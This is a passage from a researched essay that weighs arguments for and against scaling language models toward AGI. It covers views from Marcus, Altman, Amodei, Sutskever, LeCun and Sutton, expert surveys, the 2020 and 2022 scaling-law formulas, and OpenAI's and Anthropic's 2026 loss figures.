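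The theory also does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

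### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and AI researchers

A model that has only been pretrained imitates its sources, including their mistakes. According to The Decoder, Pachocki told Nature that pretraining gives a model a "world model", a kind of map of reality without conscious structure or a timeline. He uses the term more loosely than Marcus, who means an explicit record, because this map is spread across the network's weights.

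Supporters think reinforcement learning works on language models because of this map. The method needs some successes to reward, and a pretrained model will sometimes produce a valid proof, whereas a network with random weights almost never would. Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in the method to mid-2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that early results from a project called RLSlow convinced him that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models, and that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people.

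Pachocki also concedes that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify, which fits Marcus's doubts about progress outside mathematics and coding. He treats this as a problem to work on, and says his researchers spend a lot of time studying how capabilities generalize.

Inference compute helps because a model that writes out its working can break a problem into manageable steps and correct mistakes along the way. Developers can get this improvement after training by using more compute on each question.

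Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much these later stages add in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). He compared downloadable reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, at 52% of the speed of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A large share of the gains therefore came from something other than better prediction. They may have come from more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering, or from better methods, but the estimate doesn't separate the two. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

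The last part of the argument is that AI will speed up AI research. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025 that scientists were already telling him AI had made them two or three times more productive. He called using AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which each system helps to design a better successor. In September 2026, Pachocki said that, based on internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue at its current speed until systems were improving themselves. He described automated research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute".

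How much automation would speed up research depends on what is holding it back. Pachocki himself says that important advances in method tend to come from those with a lot of compute. If so, thousands of automated researchers sharing the same chips might think of many more experiments than they could run.

### Altman's three observations

Altman wrote the best-known short statement of the economic case in a February 2025 blog post, "Three Observations". He began by saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute.

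A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the quantity inside it grows tenfold. On Altman's account, then, going from $10 million to $100 million adds as much intelligence as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, though the second step costs a hundred times as much. His theory therefore implies diminishing returns from the start, in the sense that each extra dollar buys less intelligence than the one before.

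People also use the phrase to mean that each *tenfold* increase has begun to produce a smaller gain than the one before, which would count against Altman's formula. Marc Andreessen's remark about chips and shrinking gains, which Marcus quoted in 2024, fits either meaning. If companies were adding the same number of chips each year, the formula predicts smaller gains. If they were multiplying their chips by the same factor each year, smaller gains are evidence against it. The formula also assumes a fixed unit of intelligence, which, as Lewis argues, nobody has.

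Altman also wrote that the cost of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that people use much more of it as a result. He compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every eighteen months. As an example, he said the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, far more than the roughly twentyfold drop his own rule would give for that period. Falling prices bring in customers, but they also shorten the time in which a company can charge a high price for a model it has just paid to develop.

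Finally, Altman claimed that the social and economic value of intelligence rises "super-exponentially" as intelligence increases in equal steps. His case for spending more depends on this claim. Suppose that four models are equally spaced in intelligence, and each costs ten times as much as the one before.

| Model | Cost | Value, if each step multiplies it by 5 | Value, if the multiplier is 5, then 10, then 20 |
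|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| B | $100 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| C | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| D | $10 billion | $6.25 billion | $50 billion |

In the third column, value grows exponentially, but model D still loses money because costs grow faster. In the last column, the multiplier itself keeps growing, and the most expensive model is the best investment. Altman thinks the world resembles the last column, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. He gave figures for the fall in prices but none for the growth in value. The value he describes is value to society, and the company that pays for a model may collect only a small part of it.

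Altman acted on this conclusion in September 2025, when he announced that OpenAI wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that with ten gigawatts, AI might work out how to cure cancer.

Altman's standard for AGI is less demanding than being able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. In the same February post, he called AGI a weakly defined term and used it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Pachocki thinks an AI could be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Supporters who use these standards could think scaling has succeeded, while Marcus thinks the remaining gaps show that it has failed.

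### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when it published its scaling laws, and Branwen named him in 2020 as one of the few people who really believed in scaling. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates scaling with hypothetical figures for coding. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. These figures follow the same logarithmic pattern as Altman's formula.

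Amodei added two points that Altman's formula leaves out. First, better methods keep making it cheaper to reach a given level of capability, and companies spend the savings on more capable models because greater intelligence is so valuable. Second, what developers scale occasionally changes. From 2020 to 2023, he wrote, it was mainly pretraining, with a small amount of other training on top. In 2024 reinforcement learning became a new focus.

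In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the models' abilities rise smoothly while public opinion swings every few months between believing that AI has hit a wall and believing that a breakthrough has changed everything. He also said that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so was already speeding up work on its successors. The following month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that performance was improving with the logarithm of reinforcement learning, as it had with pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks besides mathematics contests. If that holds for tasks without a simple right answer, it weakens Marcus's objection that reinforcement learning suits only subjects in which a computer can check the work. Amodei's claim is weaker evidence than published results would be, because his company depends on people believing it.

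### Whether supporters changed the thesis

Marcus sees the move to reinforcement learning and tools as a concession that he was right. For years, he says, people told him that bigger models would be enough, and when they weren't, the same people added something else and kept calling it scaling. Supporters reply that few serious people thought pretraining alone would be enough, and that Marcus is attacking a position he has largely made up.

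Leading supporters' writing from the time mostly supports their reply. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen called GPT-3 "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. He borrowed AI researcher Yann LeCun's image of learning from raw data as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing a Transformer a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the centre of an agent that used reinforcement learning to plan and carry out thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

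Reinforcement learning was also part of OpenAI's plans from early on. Pachocki writes that the company became convinced of the importance of scale around 2017, after seeing consistent returns in programs that learned by playing against themselves, in robotics, and in networks that model language. He was writing in 2026, when it suited him to stress continuity, but Branwen described the company's bet in much the same way in 2020, as simple reinforcement learning algorithms on top of large, simple networks. Amodei told Patel that he wrote an internal document in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", listing the few things he thought mattered, including compute, data and a training objective that could keep scaling. He now gives pretraining and reinforcement learning as examples of such an objective.

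Even Nando de Freitas, who declared in May 2022 that the game was over, went on in the same statement to list what still needed work, including better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. But he regarded these as problems of scale, and he dismissed philosophizing about symbols.

Altman's record is more mixed. Marcus has complained that Altman ridiculed him in 2022 for saying that deep learning would not lead to AGI. Altman was more cautious on his blog that spring. He wrote that the image generator DALL·E 2 seemed to "understand" concepts, putting the word in quotation marks, and that AI was very hard to predict. Asked about AGI at the Cambridge Union in November 2023, he said that language models could still improve a great deal but that the field needed another breakthrough. He doubted that teaching a system to copy human text would ever enable it to discover new physics.

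Marcus took Altman's remark as agreement. Others objected that discovering new physics is a test of superintelligence, which goes beyond ordinary human ability. OpenAI had also seen its first promising results with reasoning models a few months before the remark, so Altman may already have had a candidate for the breakthrough in mind.

There is also evidence for Marcus, since some people did hold something close to the pure thesis. The blogger nostalgebraist, a sceptic writing when GPT-3 was still new, thought there were enough of them to be worth answering. *larger language models may disappoint you* set out "the argument that has people thinking GPT will lead to AGI", which began with the claim that developers could keep lowering the loss simply by adding compute and data. Branwen himself came close to the pure thesis in places. He asked how anyone could say that a model didn't truly understand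 everything if it predicted text as well as a person could.

Events also differed from what a believer in pretraining would have expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training, the cherry in Branwen's image, and that pretraining began to improve again only afterwards.

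Supporters of scaling did change their emphasis, and the popular version of the thesis was simpler than the one its main authors had written down. But this supports Marcus less than he claims. He had recommended adding explicit symbols, rules and built-in knowledge, and reinforcement learning puts none of these into the finished model. Tools support him better, because a model that writes and runs a program relies on explicit rules to get the answer.

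## Researchers who accept part of each case

Many AI researchers credit scaling with much of the recent progress but doubt it will be enough to reach AGI. Marcus presents their doubts as a sign that the field has come to agree with him, but most of them disagree with him and with one another about what is missing.

### Too much practice, too little learning

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it committed to scaling. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". He added that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever.

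He gave a fuller account a year later to Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies loved pretraining because it was a low-risk investment. More data and compute reliably produced a better model, whereas research might produce nothing. But data is finite, he said, and with computers already so large, he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. Days later he clarified that current methods would keep improving, though "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

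Sutskever thinks models lack the ability to generalise. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and then, when the user complains, brings back the first, even though the same models do very well on hard tests. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspected that developers make the problem worse, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

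Marcus has complained for years about systems that fail outside their training, and Sutskever largely agrees about the problem but not about how to fix it. Sutskever argued that evolution may have given people much of their skill at seeing and moving, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Because people also learn these quickly and reliably, he thinks they probably have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too. This argument gives little support to Marcus's plan to build in basic notions of objects, space and time. When Patel suggested that one technique might be hard for networks to learn, Sutskever replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

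Sutskever would not describe the better method, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so outsiders cannot judge it. He also has a commercial interest in the argument. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its largest rivals, and it needs ideas to matter more than scale. He pointed out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel answered that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

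### Learning from the world instead of from text

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks the problem is what language models learn from. In early 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He later left Meta to found AMI Labs, and in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

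LeCun concedes that language models' method of predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of remarks he made in Seoul that October. Most information about the physical world is much harder to predict, so he wants to build world models, systems that learn physical regularities and cause and effect and then predict what an action would lead to. A robot with such a model could work out, before pushing a glass off a table, that it would fall.

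Marcus also calls for world models, but he means explicit records. LeCun wants a machine to learn to predict, which does not require anyone to write rules or define symbols.

As evidence, LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Sutskever questioned this example in his interview. He thought his own ability to recognise cars had been good enough for driving when he was five, so a teenager already has excellent vision at the first lesson, much of it perhaps inherited. If so, the example exaggerates how fast people learn, though it still shows that self-driving cars lack something human drivers have.

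In September 2025 Rich Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the success of neural networks at language had surprised and impressed him. But he thought language models were the wrong place to start, because they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, and because it has a goal, it can tell whether the action was good. Sutton argued that predicting text provides no such test, and that a model in use does not change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

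Patel objected that reinforcement learning gives models goals, such as solving mathematics olympiad problems. Sutton replied that a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation, but has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience.

People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of language models. He told Patel that it was an interesting question whether these models are an example of its lesson. They use massive computation, as the essay recommends, but they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, which it warns against. He expects systems that gather their own data from experience to overtake them, which would make language models an example of the approach that the essay says eventually loses.

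Patel proposed a compromise, in which a model starts with human text and then learns from experience. Sutton did not object in principle but said that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. When Patel later brought up AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on AlphaGo, Sutton pointed out that the improvement had come from learning by experience without human knowledge. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel accepted some of Sutton's criticisms but still argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Reasoning models support Patel's view so far, since developers make them by adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, but they do not show whether such a model can keep learning on the job, as a new employee does.

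Sutton's view of generalisation sounds much like Marcus's in 1998. He said that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, finds a solution to the training problems but does not favour solutions that also work elsewhere. When networks do generalise well, he said, researchers have fiddled with them until they did. But he wants better learning algorithms, and he said that general methods have "totally won" their old contest with symbolic ones.

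### Smaller models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker bases her argument on cost and model size in "On the slow death of scaling", which Dubach summarises in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Hooker accepts that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss, but finds the evidence on other tasks "murky or inconsistent". She notes that Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many parameters. Two years of submissions to a public leaderboard also show compact models increasingly beating much larger ones.

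These comparisons are good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to ability. They are weaker evidence against scaling, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. The smaller models in her examples are also newer, and their developers had better methods and data. A fairer test of size compares models from the same family. Meta also released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and it did better than the 8-billion one.

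Dubach concludes from Hooker's paper that progress will depend more on clever algorithms, good data and new architectures. Someone could fully accept this complaint about waste and still believe that neural networks will reach AGI, whereas Marcus claims that language models alone won't get there at any size. Hooker's examples count slightly against him, since they show neural networks improving a great deal through better training, with no symbolic components added.

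### What AI researchers said in a survey

The best-known figure on the wider field's views comes from a community survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In the survey, published in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

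The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

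The wording covers all current approaches, so it applies to the extended scaling thesis as well as the pure one. But "current" meant the methods of early 2025 or before, when reasoning models were only months old. The answers also don't show why respondents chose them. Someone might have ticked "unlikely" because they thought AGI needs a new architecture, the compute would cost too much, or nobody had defined AGI clearly enough.

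Another result supports Marcus more directly. Of those who answered, 61.8% said human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. That is roughly 160 people, if everyone who took the reasoning questions answered this one. What they meant is unclear, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is 50% symbolic. Only 23.7% thought that a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

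An opinion survey shows what experts believed at the time, which is some evidence about the technology because they know the methods well. But nobody has built AGI, so no expert has a record of being right about how to do it. The results also depend on which experts are surveyed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also have more to gain from optimism. The AAAI's heavily academic sample probably leans towards doubt.

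Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a newer survey from April and May 2026, in which a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for the arrival of AGI. The survey's demanding definition required an AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. A late date fits Marcus's view, but it also fits a belief that scaling will work slowly. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can favour that whether or not they expect scaling to reach AGI.

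### Whether the field has come round to Marcus

In his December 2025 post, Marcus wrote that the machine-learning community had "unwelcomed" him for his criticism and was finally starting to come around. He deserves credit for making the criticism early and in public, when it was unpopular. Sutskever's change of emphasis is evidence for Marcus's claim, because Sutskever helped lead the company that bet most heavily on scaling.

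The AAAI result is weaker evidence that opinion changed. Showing a change would require asking similar people the same question at two different times. In the same post, Marcus complains that people ignored the many academics who had never believed in scaling. If he is right, some of the 76% had always held that opinion.

People who doubt that scaling is enough also disagree about what else is needed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the camp that expects current approaches to fall short as spanning "a wide range of views". Marcus ended his post by calling for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causality. LeCun also wants world models and causality, though he means something different by a world model. The AAAI respondents give Marcus some support on symbols, but Sutton flatly rejects symbols, and Sutskever expects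 the answer to come from deep learning.

The results of 2026 challenge all these views. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun's remarks in Seoul the month before show no change in his main position. The proof does not contradict him or Sutton, because LeCun had already named mathematics as something language models do well, and in 2025 Sutton had distinguished it from learning about the world. But both views exempt the field in which the models have achieved the most, so they have to be tested in robotics, driving and learning on the job.

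The proof is also consistent with Sutskever's view, since he had said that the models would keep improving. It makes his doubt about the next hundredfold increase look less justified, although better methods may explain much of the result. His company, SSI, gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). By late August it had raised $7 billion and was possibly about to unveil a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). These resources don't necessarily mean that he has changed his mind, since he had told Patel that building the very best system takes much more compute than testing an idea. If SSI matched its rivals with a fraction of their compute, that would support his view much more strongly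 than his statements in interviews do.

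## What loss curves show about diminishing returns

Marcus said in 2024 that returns to scaling were diminishing, and a year later Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in compute would transform AI. Researchers have precisely measured one kind of return, how much a model's loss falls as developers add compute, and papers from 2020 and 2022 fitted formulas to those measurements. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the kind of loss figures that leading companies almost always keep secret.

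### The formula of 2020

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Its formula for compute is:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger network and more text.

Because the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). If one training run cost $1 million, a run that reached half its loss would cost about $1 trillion at the same price per operation.

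Equal percentage cuts also mean shrinking absolute gains. A model with a loss of 2.0 would reach 1.78 with ten times the compute, 1.59 with a hundred times and 1.42 with a thousand times. Like Altman's formula, this one predicted diminishing returns from the start. Only results worse than it predicted would show that scaling had begun to fail.

The formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that a developer with enough money could bring the loss as close to zero as it liked, and no model can predict text perfectly. The researchers who published it pointed this out and expected the trend to flatten eventually.

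### A floor under the loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, the average error that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite text, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69. The term with N is the extra error from a network too small to capture every pattern, and the term with D is the extra error from too little text. The constants A and B, about 406 and 411, set the size of those errors, and the exponents set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

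The formula shows how a smaller model can beat a larger one. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which the team built to test its theory, used roughly the same compute but had only 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most benchmarks. The 2020 paper had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase network size and training text in equal proportion.

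The table applies the formula to larger versions of Chinchilla, with N and D growing equally. "Removable loss" is the loss above the floor of 1.69.

| Compute | Removable loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 1.937 | |
| 10 times | 0.175 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 0.124 | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 0.088 | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase cuts the removable loss by about 29%. Most of the total loss is a floor that scaling can't reduce, so the total falls by only 3.7%, then 2.7%, then 2.0%. The formula is consistent with both Marcus's and Branwen's views. The shrinking improvements would support Marcus if ability depended on total loss. But if Branwen is right about the last small reductions in loss, the removable part is what matters, and it keeps falling at a steady rate.

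In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, and separately Tomer Porian and colleagues, traced most of the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 papers to details such as how the earlier paper counted parameters and tuned its small models. The same year Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the 2022 data from a published chart and refitted the formula, putting the floor at 1.82 and the exponents at 0.35 and 0.37. With their numbers, Chinchilla's removable loss is about 0.16, a third less than in the original fit, so a modest change in the estimated floor greatly changes how much room for improvement seems to be left.

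Neither formula gives the loss of a 2026 model, because the constants depend on the text, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and the training methods. A better training method can lower the whole curve, so when the loss of a company's models falls over time, the company may have used more compute or found a way to get more from the same compute.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

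In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, which was held out of training. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to pass each limit only once they could better understand and monitor their models.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, with one of the newest at about 0.76. These losses are below DeepMind's floor of 1.69 because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. The three models' perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so the last of these models has about the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

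Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 published losses, leaving out a further, internal OpenAI model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report. The faster line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain than the figure of 7.1 suggests.

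The slower line includes an even flatter stretch after GPT-4. Most of the early fall, about 0.08, came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two years after GPT-4, the reasoning model o3 had a loss of about 0.90, almost the same as GPT-4's. Mowshowitz notes on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was also little better at prediction. He dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3.

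### How far the figures support Marcus

In November 2024, Marcus cited OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model as evidence of diminishing returns. OpenAI released it three months later as GPT-4.5. Many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

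OpenAI's loss figures confirm much of what Marcus wrote about pretraining. For nearly three years, the company that had done most to promote scaling released models that, except for GPT-4.5, were hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting code. Marcus had only weak evidence at the time, but he was right about this, and supporters of scaling who described pretraining as a smooth and continuing success were wrong about OpenAI.

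GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of about 0.876 against about 0.904 for GPT-4o. OpenAI had put more into pretraining GPT-4.5 than any of its other models, and it was also the best predictor of its time, as one would expect if scaling still lowered loss. The losses of the other models from those years may have stayed level because OpenAI had stopped using its additional compute for pretraining.

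Epoch AI explains why a company would do that. From about September 2024, developers could gain at least as much from tripling the compute used for later training as from tripling the compute used for pretraining. On Epoch AI's rough figures, OpenAI had spent $200 million pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on its later training. Tripling the smaller sum would cost an extra $4 million, and tripling the larger one an extra $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5's overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. At those prices, a company would let its loss curve go flat even if the scaling laws held perfectly.

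This supports a modest version of Marcus's claim, that by late 2024 extra pretraining had become a worse use of money than the alternative. It doesn't show that pretraining could bring no further improvement, and the figures for 2026 are strong evidence against that. Marcus declared the belief in scale dead in December 2025, and the break in METR's fit comes about two months later. If OpenAI had run out of useful text in 2024, or if its models had come close to the loss floor, their loss could not have dropped from about 0.90 to 0.76.

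Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes textbooks on building language models, had been saying for a year that pretraining was still improving but was too boring to get attention. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation. The title describes 2026 well and GPT-4.5 fairly well, but not most of the models OpenAI released in between.

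Raschka also says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so the chart doesn't show how much compute each improvement took. Returns to scaling are the improvement that each increase in compute brings, so the chart can't prove that they collapsed in the flat years or recovered during the steep fall of 2026. If better methods produced most of that fall, it doesn't give much support to the pure scaling thesis either.

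### Doubts about the figures

Only OpenAI has the test material, so no outsider can repeat the measurement. OpenAI also admits that the set is small, which makes each loss less precise. This matters less when comparing models, because every model predicted the same code and an unusually hard passage would have raised all their losses. The greater risk is that the sample doesn't represent other text well.

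A change of tokenizer may distort the earlier figures. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the larger tokenizer vocabulary it adopted between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which was about twice the size of the old one. A larger vocabulary generally splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 30. That averages 1.0 per token over 30 tokens but 1.2 over 25, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o was better than its loss suggests, and models improved more during the flat years than the curve shows. The change came in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain the break in 2026.

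Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about the limits of scaling, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of how loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. One of Ord's objections is that OpenAI measured loss only on code, while companies have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it doesn't predict anything else better. Raschka's example of the boring work that improves pretraining is deciding how much code to put in the training mix, and adding more would lower loss on code more than most other losses.

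Ivanov measured downloadable models on code, web pages and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. A model that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and his results hardly changed when he switched between them. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's models, so he could not check whether the steep fall of 2026 would also appear on ordinary prose.

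### Explanations of the break

If the fall is real, it could be the start of a new, faster trend, or OpenAI could be catching up. An anonymous forum writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up, and criticises METR's article for leaving that explanation out. By gw's account, OpenAI tried and failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then around March 2026 finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

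By gw's count, another five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates are that a company's largest training runs take three to four months each, so there was time for at least one more large run, and perhaps for several that overlapped. OpenAI could have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then used computing capacity it couldn't use well before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that it is the simplest explanation and that any other has to improve on it.

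If the steep line reflects catching up, the underlying rate of progress is much slower. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the newest model in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15, or about 0.04 a year. Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field when the loss is between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss kept falling at the steep line's rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months, but at 0.04 a year it would take about a year and a half. The next few models should show which rate is more accurate.

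Anthropic's figures fit gw's explanation. After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, METR added a comparison to its article. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, as Techkoll reports. Anthropic therefore had less catching up to do. Its steadier progress suggests that the plateau Marcus noticed was largely OpenAI's own problem and not a general limit on pretraining.

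METR's researchers also had to explain why neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index sped up in early 2026, when the loss began to fall faster. On December 5 Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested a reason in a research note, a format that gets less review than METR's reports. According to Techkoll's summary, their hypothesis is that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how much they gain from producing many. The benchmarks behind both indices do not limit how much working a model writes, so a model can score better by using its working more effectively, with little change in its loss.

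When a model writes 10,000 tokens of working to solve a problem, slightly better guesses at each token help, but so does noticing and correcting earlier mistakes, a skill that reinforcement learning teaches. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from that kind of skill until 2025 and more from better prediction in 2026, while the total rose at a steady rate. This would mean that gains from longer working slowed at about the time that gains from prediction sped up. That would be a convenient coincidence, although moving chips and researchers back to pretraining leaves fewer for other work, which could explain some of the timing.

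### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to argue that a limit based on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable. The table gives his figures as they appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports the same figures but gives a single range of losses for the first three models.

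| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict code equally well, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher on the public index. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index rose by about 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. O1's lead, which does not show up in the loss, therefore equals more than a year of progress at the faster rate.

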